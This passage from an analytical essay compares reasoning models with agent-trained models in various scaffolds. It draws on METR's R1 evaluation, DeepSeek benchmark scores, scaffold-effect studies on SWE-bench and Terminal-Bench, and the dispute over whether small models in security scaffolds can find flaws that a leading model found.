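2. It proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, for variety.
3. It scores each of the six commands twice, from −2 to 2.
4. The scaffold runs the command with the highest average score and returns the result.

METR then adapted Triframe to R1. Since R1 had no function calling, METR had it write each command in a marked block of code and ran only the first block. METR also removed R1's long chains of thought from the history it sent back at each step. These changes took less than a week and noticeably improved R1's results on a separate set of practice tasks.

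R1's time horizon was slightly over 35 minutes, compared with slightly under 33 minutes for DeepSeek-V3, which did not have the reasoning training. METR found the small gap surprising because R1 was far ahead of V3 on reasoning tests, with a lead of 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software, the lead was only 7 points. METR also ran both models on six AI research tasks in the AIDE scaffold, where R1 again did only marginally better than V3. With 16 hours per task, R1 scored about as well as o1, the finished version of o1-preview, did in one hour.

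The mistakes look like those of a model that had never worked in a loop. R1 sometimes called a tool within its chain of thought and then made up the result. When told to return exactly one command, it returned none or several. It was also poor at recovering from its own errors and would fail to fix the same code over several attempts. The invented results may come directly from the way DeepSeek trained R1, which received nothing from outside during training and had to generate everything it needed to answer.

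METR notes that o1-preview's gain over GPT-4o on its agentic tasks was much larger than R1's gain over V3. One possible reason is that o1-preview had agent training that OpenAI did not describe. Another is that GPT-4o was a weaker starting point than V3, which METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed level with the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

R1 ended up slightly ahead of o1-preview. Both were well behind the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released with a feature for operating a computer. In March 2025, the same month as the report on R1, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes, on a different set of tasks.

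METR called its elicitation of R1 moderate. The gap between R1 and V3 was even smaller on another set of tasks. METR also wrote that basic training for agency might make R1 a significantly better agent, and DeepSeek tried such training the same year.

### R1 against a successor trained for agents

DeepSeek released an updated version of R1, called R1-0528, in May 2025. According to DeepSeek's description, reproduced in NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025), the update used more computing power and better training methods, raised the score on AIME 2025 from 70% to 87.5%, and improved support for function calling. R1-0528 was therefore less purely a reasoning model than the original, although DeepSeek still presented it mainly as one.

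DeepSeek-V3.1 followed in August. DeepSeek announced it as "our first step toward the agent era" and said post-training had improved its tool use and multi-step work. The release included example prompts for a coding agent, a Python agent and a search agent (Willison, 2025, *DeepSeek 3.1*). V3.1 can answer with or without a chain of thought.

DeepSeek published scores for both models side by side:

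| Test | What the agent has to do | R1-0528 | V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, with search | answer short factual questions | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with search and Python | answer very hard academic questions | 24.8% | 29.8% |
| BrowseComp | find facts that take long browsing to track down | 8.9% | 30.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fix real bugs in Python projects | 44.6% | 66.0% |
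| SWE-bench Multilingual | fix bugs in other programming languages | 30.5% | 54.5% |
| Terminal-Bench | complete jobs at a command line | 5.7% | 31.3% |

The first row is the best result for scaffolding. Without search, R1-0528 answers 27.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly. A search tool more than tripled that score and put it about one point behind V3.1's. Most of these questions need one good search and a careful reading of the results, so agent training added little for people who wanted a reasoning model that could look things up.

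The gap widens as tasks need more steps. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added 7.1 points to R1-0528's score and 13.9 to V3.1's, although R1-0528 scored slightly higher without them. V3.1 found more than three times as many answers as R1-0528 on BrowseComp and completed more than five times as many jobs on Terminal-Bench. Small differences in reliability per step could produce a gap of that size. If every Terminal-Bench job took twenty steps and one bad step ruined it, V3.1's 31.3% success rate would imply 94% reliability per step, and R1-0528's 5.7% would imply 87%. These percentages are only illustrative, since real jobs vary in length and allow some recovery.

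DeepSeek's older chat model, the March 2025 update of V3, scored 13.3% on Terminal-Bench, more than twice R1-0528's score, and 45.4% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as R1-0528. Like METR's test, these results suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning training did little for its models' agency, and it may have made them worse at working in a command line loop.

How much of V3.1's lead came from agent training is less certain, because DeepSeek changed several things at once:

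- It continued the pretraining of the underlying model on about 840 billion more tokens, mainly so that the model could handle longer texts. Tool loops produce long texts, so this alone may have helped.
- V3.1 ran the coding and command line tests without a chain of thought, whereas R1-0528 always uses one. V3.1 accepts general tool calls only in the mode without it.
- V3.1 was also better than the March version of V3 at ordinary programming problems that need no tools, with 56.4% against 43.0% on LiveCodeBench.

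The scaffolds weren't identical either. On the search tests, R1-0528 followed a fixed workflow, while V3.1 called the search tool itself. The SWE-bench scores come from DeepSeek's internal framework for code agents, and only Terminal-Bench used a public scaffold, Terminus 1, which came with the benchmark. But general reasoning ability explains little of the difference, since V3.1 with a chain of thought scored 80.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and R1-0528 scored 81.0%.

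### What share the scaffold replaced

R1-0528 has a second SWE-bench Verified score, which fills a third cell of the four-cell comparison. NVIDIA reports 57.6%, which DeepSeek measured in Agentless, a scaffold by academic researchers. Agentless has no open-ended tool loop. It follows a fixed sequence, so the model never has to decide what to do next. The model locates the code that probably contains the bug and writes possible fixes, and the program then selects one with the help of tests.

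| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek's agent framework | Agentless |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 (little or no agent training) | 44.6% | 57.6% |
| V3.1 (agent training) | 66.0% | no result |

Treating DeepSeek's framework as the minimal scaffold and Agentless as the best one, the share replaced is:

**(57.6 − 44.6) ÷ (66.0 − 44.6) = 13.0 ÷ 21.4 ≈ 0.61**

On this test, a better-suited scaffold closed about three-fifths of the gap between the two models, leaving R1-0528 8.4 points behind V3.1. The gain was much larger than expected from METR's work on GPT-4, and it is the strongest evidence in this comparison for the objection.

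The figure could be too low or too high. If longer pretraining produced part of V3.1's lead, agent training contributed less than 21.4 points and the true share is higher. But DeepSeek's framework may have suited V3.1 better than R1-0528. If R1-0528 could have scored 50% in a loop designed for it, the share would fall to 7.6 ÷ 16, or just under half.

Agentless works because the steps for fixing bugs are known in advance, so its program can supply the plan instead of the model. The result is a good bug-fixer with very little agency. Nobody can write such a program for a task whose steps they don't know beforehand. Most of the tasks people want agents for are of this kind, as are most of those that worry Bengio. AIDE has the same limit, since it needs a score for each attempt.

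For Terminal-Bench, only the denominator can be calculated (31.3 − 5.7 = 25.6 points), because DeepSeek gave results for only one scaffold. METR's R1 test covers only one combination of model and scaffold, the model without agent training in a scaffold adapted to it.

The data on o1-preview are even less conclusive. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 41.3% on SWE-bench Verified and that a new version of o1, which supported function calling, scored 48.9%. But the new version also scored 79.2% on AIME 2024, up from 42.0% for o1-preview, so the 7.6 extra points on SWE-bench could easily have come from better reasoning.

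### How soon trained agents overtook the wrapped reasoners

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. About six weeks later, Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did much better than o1-preview on METR's tasks. In December, OpenAI released a successor to o1-preview in the API with function calling. It completed 73.5% of the retail cases and 54.2% of the airline cases on TAU-bench, which tests how an agent serves simulated customers using a company's tools and rules.

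DeepSeek took longer, releasing V3.1 seven months after the original R1, though only twelve weeks after R1-0528. A month later, on 22 September 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released V3.1-Terminus, with further work on its coding and search agents. DeepSeek reports that the update raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 66.0% to 68.4% and the Terminal-Bench score from 31.3% to 36.7%, while scores on most tests without tools barely changed. A month of further agent work on an already trained model therefore added 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench, nearly as much as R1-0528's entire score on that test.

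Agent training did not move DeepSeek noticeably closer to the leading American companies. In March 2025 METR judged the best open-weight models to be about seven months behind the best models overall on its tasks. It later found that mid-2025 DeepSeek models matched leading models from late 2024. In 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, ran DeepSeek V4 in a plain tool loop and put the gap between leading American and Chinese models at roughly eight months. These estimates use different tests, but they suggest that a developer has to train for agency just to avoid falling further behind.

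While other companies sell agents that are better at long tasks, outsiders have little reason to build a tool loop around a reasoning model released without agent training. Wrapped reasoning models would matter much more if all the leading developers withheld agent training, because the wrapped models would then be the best agents available. DeepSeek's results suggest that they would improve slowly at long, open-ended tasks, where two rounds of reasoning training brought almost no gain, and faster at jobs that someone could break into fixed steps. With an open-weight model like R1, outsiders could also do the agent training themselves.

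## One coding model in many scaffolds

R1-0528 gained 13 points at fixing bugs when DeepSeek moved it to a better-suited scaffold. Programmers outside the AI companies have built dozens of scaffolds for the same job, many of which run on the same few models, so their scores suggest how much a scaffold adds to a given model. The results conflict. In some comparisons, changing the scaffold moves a model's score by 20 or 30 points, while in others a loop of about 100 lines does as well as a large framework.

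### How SWE-bench scores an agent

Most of these comparisons use SWE-bench, a collection of real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the report and a copy of the project's code from just before the developers fixed the problem. It searches and edits the code until it decides to stop. A grading program then takes over:

1. It collects the agent's edits and applies them to the code.
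2. It runs the tests that came with the developers' own fix, which the agent has not seen.
3. It counts the task as solved if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do.

A sound fix can therefore fail if, for example, it renames a function that the tests call. The prompt on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page includes a warning not to modify the tests for this reason. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it solves. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that people have checked and found solvable, so each is worth 0.2 points.

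A SWE-bench score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Anthropic made this point in a post about its own scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding that open-source developers and startups had greatly improved results by building scaffolds around the same model. Outside teams cannot train a leading model but can rent one through an API, so they tend to choose the same model and compete on the scaffold. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) counted 15 entries on SWE-bench Verified that used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) lists ten that used only Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of which scored 76.8%.

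### Comparisons with large gaps

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores vary by 20 points across the scaffolds listed in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026). The model scored 33.6% with SWE-agent, which gives it special commands for searching and editing code, and 53.6% with PatchPilot, which takes it through set stages such as finding the bug, reproducing it and checking the fix.

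Part of this range probably comes from differences in the model, because the SWE-agent entry dates from June 2024 and Anthropic released an improved model under the same name in October. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) compares two entries that used the October version. Anthropic's entry, a plain loop with a shell and an editing tool, scored 49%. OpenHands, a much larger open-source scaffold, scored 53%, a difference of about 20 tasks.

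The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared the strongest model in a basic tool loop with the strongest agent built with an outside scaffold. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the largest difference on SWE-bench in late 2024, when outside scaffolds increased the average success rate by "almost 40%". This is probably a relative gain rather than 40 percentage points, because a basic loop already scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified in October 2024 and the best entry of any kind had reached only 75.2% by June 2025. AISI also found that a new model in a basic loop had never caught up with the best agent built on the previous generation. The gap had begun to close in its latest tests, which covered models up to October 2025. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds were becoming less useful, the benchmark was nearly solved, or scaffold builders were still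 adapting to the newest models.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks, including a set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They tried those tasks in both SWE-agent and a general-purpose scaffold of their own. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 54% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 6% in the general-purpose scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that two stronger models on the same leaderboard each fell by 34 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. With 50 tasks, chance can easily move a score by 7 points in either direction, but not by 34.

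Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of work. Each model ran in three scaffolds:

- ReAct, the basic tool loop.
- A scaffold with three roles, in which one copy of the model plans, one acts and one reviews the work.
- A scaffold in which the model first writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out.

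On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in ReAct and 84% in the three-role scaffold. These figures exclude attempts affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's servers. If those attempts count as failures, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrinks from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5's gap was only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Before running the tests, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. That prediction failed on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap of any model.

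Starace's ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool, so the gap is partly due to the tools. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so the planning step in some scaffolds may have replaced some of the reasoning the models would otherwise have done.

Gaps of this size also appear on other kinds of computer work. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on a Mac desktop, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39.2% of tasks in the baseline scaffold and 73.7% in OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 led in the baseline with 58.4% but fell behind when both models had better scaffolds. The survey by Guo and colleagues also covers Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command line jobs. Among the 20 models with results there in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 13.6 points. Opus 4.6 got its lowest score, 58.0%, in Claude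 Code, Anthropic's own product, and its highest, 76.4%, in Meta-Harness, a scaffold by academic researchers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's command line tool and 80.2% in TongAgents. These entries come from different teams with different settings, but they suggest that outsiders can get more out of a model than its developer's own product does.

### Comparisons with small gaps

Elaborate scaffolds had lost most of their advantage on bug fixing by late 2025. Mini-SWE-agent is a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model a command line and little else. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Guo and colleagues. OpenHands, which adds file editing, web browsing and an interactive Python session, scored 77.6%, or four more tasks out of 500. Anthropic reported 80.9% for the same model in its own scaffold.

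METR got a similar result on longer tasks in February 2026. It had already measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and of GPT-5 in Triframe, the scaffold it had adapted for R1. It then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. To see how much of the difference could be due to chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its data. Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, essentially a tie. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%, so Codex may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

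Some of the failures came from using these products without a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In a task that limited the number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes used up most of them with a script that didn't print the answers. METR noted that programmers mostly use both products interactively and check the work as it proceeds, so the products may be more useful in everyday work than in this test.

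The largest comparison of this kind is in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench, and Dan and colleagues first repaired it, because its hidden tests often rejected correct work. In one task the instructions led agents to report an application as "Sample.app", while the test accepted only "Sample". They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and kept 642. They then ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds, once per task in each combination:

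| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Mini-SWE-agent has a single command line tool, and Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Dan and colleagues calculated that the choice of task explained 31.7% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.65% and the scaffold 0.29%. Particular pairings of model and scaffold explained another 0.36%, and the remaining 65% was unexplained variation between runs.

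The figure of 0.3% makes the scaffold look less important than it was. Each run either succeeds or fails, and with outcomes like these even a large difference in success rates explains little of the variance. If half the runs use a scaffold with success rate *a* and the other half use one with rate *b*, and *p* is the average of the two, then:

**scaffold's share of the variance = ((*a* − *b*) ÷ 2)² ÷ (*p* × (1 − *p*))**

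Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores of 33.6% and 53.6% differ by 20 points, which anyone using the agent would notice, but this gap explains about 4% of the variance (0.1² ÷ (0.436 × 0.564)). In the table, the average score ranges from 92.2% to 95.2% across the scaffolds and from 88.5% to 97.1% across the models. The model therefore mattered about three times as much as the scaffold in percentage points, and about nine times as much in variance.

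### Why the results disagree

The ratio between the two effects depends heavily on which models and scaffolds the researchers choose. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and got the opposite result to Dan and colleagues. Their simplest scaffold did not retry failed tool calls or shorten long histories, while their fullest one did both, checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier state. Changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 for changing the model. But Zhang and colleagues had picked deliberately different scaffolds and models that were close together on a public leaderboard, while Dan and colleagues used finished scaffolds and included one clearly weaker model. Zhang and colleagues say their ratio is not universal, and neither is the one in SWE-Bench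 Pro V2.

Faulty scaffolds account for some of the largest gaps. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a scaffold can fail silently, making the model appear weak when the program around it is broken. For example, OpenAI removed one setting from the API for o3 and o4-mini, and several scaffolds that relied on it stopped working until the team repaired them. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tests, two scaffolds would not install on some of the test machines without a patch, and a version conflict caused 13 runs to fail. METR found that its scoring code had rejected correct answers over stray spaces and line breaks. Other scaffolds work but suit the task poorly, which may explain much of the gap between SWE-agent and the general-purpose scaffold.

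The low end of these ranges matters little for the objection, because an outsider whose agent solved 6% of its tasks would fix the scaffold or switch to another. The useful comparison is between a basic loop that works and the best scaffold available. On SWE-bench Verified, the difference was about 5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 for Opus 4.5. It was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2, a plain scaffold, which was 13.5 points lower than in Meta-Harness.

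Scaffolds that score higher often use more tokens. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 read a median of 755,000 tokens per attempt in Meta-Harness and 79,000 in Terminus 2. Some of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens, and a study with a tight token limit would not show it. METR checked for this by raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million, which barely changed the time horizon. Using more tokens does not always raise the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, while tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

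Easy benchmarks also hide differences between scaffolds. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add little. Dan and colleagues report that on the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in each scaffold and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, so the scaffold made little difference to these two models even on hard problems. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

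The last explanation is that a model trained inside one scaffold does worse in others. In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this a "home-field advantage". On ten long scenarios, such as building a board game one feature at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.3% in Anthropic's scaffold, 50.8% in the researchers' own and 47.1% in OpenAI's. GPT-5.2 did best in OpenAI's scaffold, but by only 1.3 points. The open-weight model GLM-4.6 also did best in Anthropic's scaffold, and Li and colleagues suggest its developer may have trained it for that style of scaffold.

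Ten scenarios are not many, and other results point the other way. Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct on METR's tasks, and Opus 4.6 did worst in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, trained to fix bugs, solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands and 62.4% in SWE-agent. At least some of what a model learns from agent training therefore works in more than one scaffold.

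### What this implies for models without agent training

Nearly all of these studies changed the scaffold around models that already had agent training, so they fill only the two trained-model cells of the four-cell comparison. For Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, those cells are 76.8% in a minimal loop and 80.9% in the best scaffold. The other two are empty because Anthropic has not released a version of the model without agent training. A large gap between scaffolds therefore doesn't show that a clever scaffold can turn any strong reasoner into a strong agent, and a small gap doesn't show that outsiders can add very little.

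We can't safely assume that an untrained model would gain the same 4 points, and it might gain more. A trained model has learned to run the tests after each edit and to go back when a plan fails, so a scaffold that enforces these habits adds little. An untrained model lacks them, and the scaffold could supply them. The convergence that AISI noticed would fit this explanation if developers have been training into their models what scaffolds used to provide.

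But an untrained model might also gain less, because elaborate scaffolds require skills that come from training, such as calling tools in the right format, keeping useful notes and handing work to a second copy of the model. Starace's results give this some support. Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in that study, fell from 48% on the easier questions to 23% in the scaffold that separates planning from action.

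Direct evidence has to come from models with little agent training, and it supports the objection more than one might expect. *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists SWE-bench Verified scores for several models in Agentless, the fixed-sequence scaffold that had helped R1-0528. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much the better agent in METR's tests, but its advantage nearly disappeared when the program decided every next step. Its best score in any scaffold on Guo and colleagues' list, 53.6%, was only 4.4 points above R1's Agentless score. That was the state of the art in early 2025, but by the end of the year Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a 100-line loop.

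Scaffolds also made a large difference on WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, before developers did much agent training, solved 13.1% of the tasks with only the basic prompt, according to Guo and colleagues. It solved 31.4% in BrowserGym, a general-purpose browser scaffold, and 54.6% in a specialised one called WebOperator. Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model, solved 51.2% in BrowserGym and 71.6% in its best scaffold. GPT-4o in WebOperator thus scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro in BrowserGym, but 17 points below Gemini 3 Pro's best result.

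These scores come from different papers, and Guo and colleagues warn that the systems differ in more than their scaffolds. WebArena also has only a few websites, so developers can tailor a scaffold to them. R1's result is similarly limited because Agentless works only for fixing bugs.

Scaffolding does much less for a weak model. In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics card. They used AppWorld, where an agent writes code to complete everyday tasks across nine simulated apps. The model often lost details from earlier in the run, such as passwords, or repeated the same failed command. McClendon and colleagues therefore used three copies of the model: one summarised the history and preserved the important details, a second chose the actions, and a third corrected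 the code without seeing the conversation, so that it would not repeat the earlier mistakes.

The success rate rose from 3.0% to 5.9% (5 to 10 of 168 tasks) in a compressed version of the model, and from 5.4% to 8.9% (9 to 15 tasks) in the full version. McClendon and colleagues describe this as roughly doubling performance. GPT-4o had solved 48.8% when the benchmark came out. The scaffold fixed some mechanical failures, but the agent still failed more than nine times in ten. The experiment only partly tests a model without agent training, since Alibaba, Qwen3's developer, had trained it to call tools. It mainly shows that a scaffold needs a capable model. The proposal to withhold agency is about strong reasoners, which would bring far more capability to a scaffold than Qwen3-8B did.

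### Models that write scaffolds

Good scaffolds take skilled people a lot of time, and this has been one of the practical limits on what outsiders can do. Models can now do part of the work. In *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 writes the scaffold for a cheaper model, GPT-5 mini:

1. GPT-5 mini attempts a handful of practice tasks in a very basic scaffold.
2. Opus 4.5 searches the records of these attempts for the reasons behind each success or failure, and proposes changes to the instructions, tools, workflow or stored notes.
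3. It combines the proposals and keeps those that should help with the whole type of task.
4. GPT-5 mini tries again in the new scaffold.

Scaffolds produced in two rounds with about 20 practice tasks raised GPT-5 mini's average score across 13 sets of new tasks to 66.2%, from 60.1% in the best scaffold that people had designed. The gain was largest on programming problems that use NumPy, a mathematics library, where the score rose from 64.5% to 77.0%. It was very small on SWE-bench Verified, where the scores correspond to three more solved tasks out of 211 for one software project and one more out of 55 for another. People have spent years on scaffolds for fixing bugs, so there may have been little room for improvement.

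Automated design has done better on command line jobs. A program that searches for better scaffold code produced Meta-Harness, which gave Opus 4.6 its best score on Terminal-Bench. Zhang and colleagues cite another system that rewrote a scaffold for GPT-5.4 and raised the model's score on the same benchmark from 69.7% to 77.0%. The 2023 post on the agency overhang predicted that models would do this kind of work.

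This makes it easier for outsiders to add agency to a reasoner, but the method has two requirements that limit how much. It needs practice tasks that can be scored reliably, which exist for bug fixing and mathematics but not for most long, open-ended projects. It also needs a capable model to rewrite the scaffold. When Hao and colleagues replaced Opus 4.5 with GPT-5 mini in that role, the scaffolds failed to beat the human designs in most areas. GPT-5 mini is weaker than Opus 4.5 in general, so this does not show that the rewriter needs agent training. But searching through long records and testing changes is agentic work, and Opus 4.5 had been trained for it. Outsiders could pay for a competitor's agent to build the scaffold unless every leading developer withheld agent training, in which case outsiders would have to start with a scaffold written by hand.

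## Security scaffolds built outside the model developers

Searching code for security flaws resembles fixing bugs, except that the agent has no bug report and must find the fault itself, sometimes in a project of millions of lines. Outsiders have built many scaffolds for this work, and some argue that a good one around a small, cheap model can do much of what a leading model does. The argument became a public dispute in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

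### The stages of a bug-finding scaffold

Most of these scaffolds divide the work in roughly the same way:

1. **Choose the code.** An ordinary program can do this by searching for patterns that often accompany flaws, or by sending every file in turn. Some scaffolds have a model rank the files.
2. **Inspect it.** The model reads one piece of code and reports anything that looks wrong. This takes knowledge and careful reasoning, but one call may be enough.
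3. **Verify the report.** Someone has to show that the fault really occurs, usually by running the program. The model writes a test, looks at the result and tries again, so this stage needs a tool loop.
4. **Filter out false alarms.** Further calls try to disprove each report. The model needs good judgement and a way to look up related code.
5. **Patch the fault.** The model writes a fix and the scaffold runs the project's tests. A program can supply most of the order of work here, as Agentless did for R1-0528.

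Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has described a typical security scaffold. Three agents read the project and write a description of it, then a separate "hunter" agent looks for each type of attack, and other agents try to disprove what the hunters report. Cloudflare advises others to build such scaffolds so that they can swap in any model.

Verification depends most on the loop. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models the source code of real programs and asked for an input that would make the program take a particular branch. Seven models running in Claude Code succeeded on 19.3% of tasks on average without feedback on their attempts, and on 36.4% when a tool reported how close each attempt had come. The feedback raised GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, from 1.7% to 23.3%, but raised the strongest model, Qwen3.8-Max, only from 50%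 to 55%.

### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE, which sells a system for finding and repairing flaws, responded to Anthropic's announcement within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported how eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, performed on code containing flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

The task was much narrower than the one Anthropic had set. Fort gave each model only the faulty function, with notes on what it did and where its input came from. Some prompts included hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when a number grows too large and wraps around. Each model had to answer in a single call, without tools or any way to run code.

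All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Fort thought DeepSeek's R1, which had little or no agent training, gave arguably the most precise answer. The models did much worse on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fully explained it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

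A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after the repair. Fort ran six of the models three times each on both versions. All 18 answers about the faulty version were right, but 12 of the 18 about the repaired version were wrong, including all three from R1. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A model that called every function faulty would also have been right every time on the faulty version, so the original result means little without the test on the repaired version.

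Fort concluded that the advantage in this field lies in the system around the model, meaning the choice of code, the repeated checks and the trust of the people who maintain the software. AISLE has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. Fort called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, and said he had not tested them with tools or in a loop. In his view, the false alarms show why the system matters. But the test covered only the inspection stage and included no such system, so it could not show that a scaffold makes up for a weak model.

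### The objection that finding the code is the hard part

Critics replied that Fort had skipped the hardest stage. One commenter on the forum post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the full task to finding a needle in a haystack, and AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw.

The false alarms make the haystack much worse. Suppose a share *b* of all functions contain a flaw, the model reports a fraction *s* of those, and it wrongly reports a fraction *f* of the sound ones. Then:

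**share of reports that are real = *s* × *b* ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))**

In a project with 100,000 functions, of which 100 are faulty, a model with *s* = 1 and *f* = 12/18, as in Fort's test, would report all 100 flaws along with 66,600 false alarms. About one report in 670 would be real. If *f* fell to 1%, about one report in 11 would be real. A newly repaired function looks a lot like a faulty one, so the rate of false alarms on ordinary code is probably well below two-thirds. But even a low rate can produce more false alarms than people can check.

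Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection directly. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, gave three leading commercial models and two models from open-source developers the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight tries per flaw, and the models named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of the 80 tries. When given only the function, all three commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw in every try, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the OpenBSD flaw all eight times.

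Semgrep took this as evidence that discovery is far harder than confirming someone else's finding. It also found that the models did consistently better when an ordinary program first picked out suspicious places to examine. So an outsider can do part of the search without any model, and this result is closer to Fort's position than the title suggests.

Whole-file results also depend on the method. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw, and that Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one. Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. Vidoc's scans cost less than $30 per file.

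### Scanning a kernel without a tool loop

Fort's second test dealt with part of the objection. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a scanner that sends every file in a project through the same stages:

1. A cheap model writes a short briefing on the file, including where outside input enters.
2. A second call looks for flaws, using the briefing and some worked examples.
3. Further calls review each suspected flaw over several rounds and can search the rest of the project for related code. A final call decides whether to keep it.

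The model never runs code or decides which file to look at next, so it needs very little agency. The review rounds greatly reduced the false alarms. Three models appear in both of Fort's tests of the FreeBSD flaw, with three tries on each version of the code:

| Model | Single call, function only: flaw found | Single call: repaired code cleared | Scanner, whole file: flaw found | Scanner: repaired code cleared |
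|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The smaller models found the flaw less often than before, but GPT-OSS-20b stopped raising false alarms about the repaired version.

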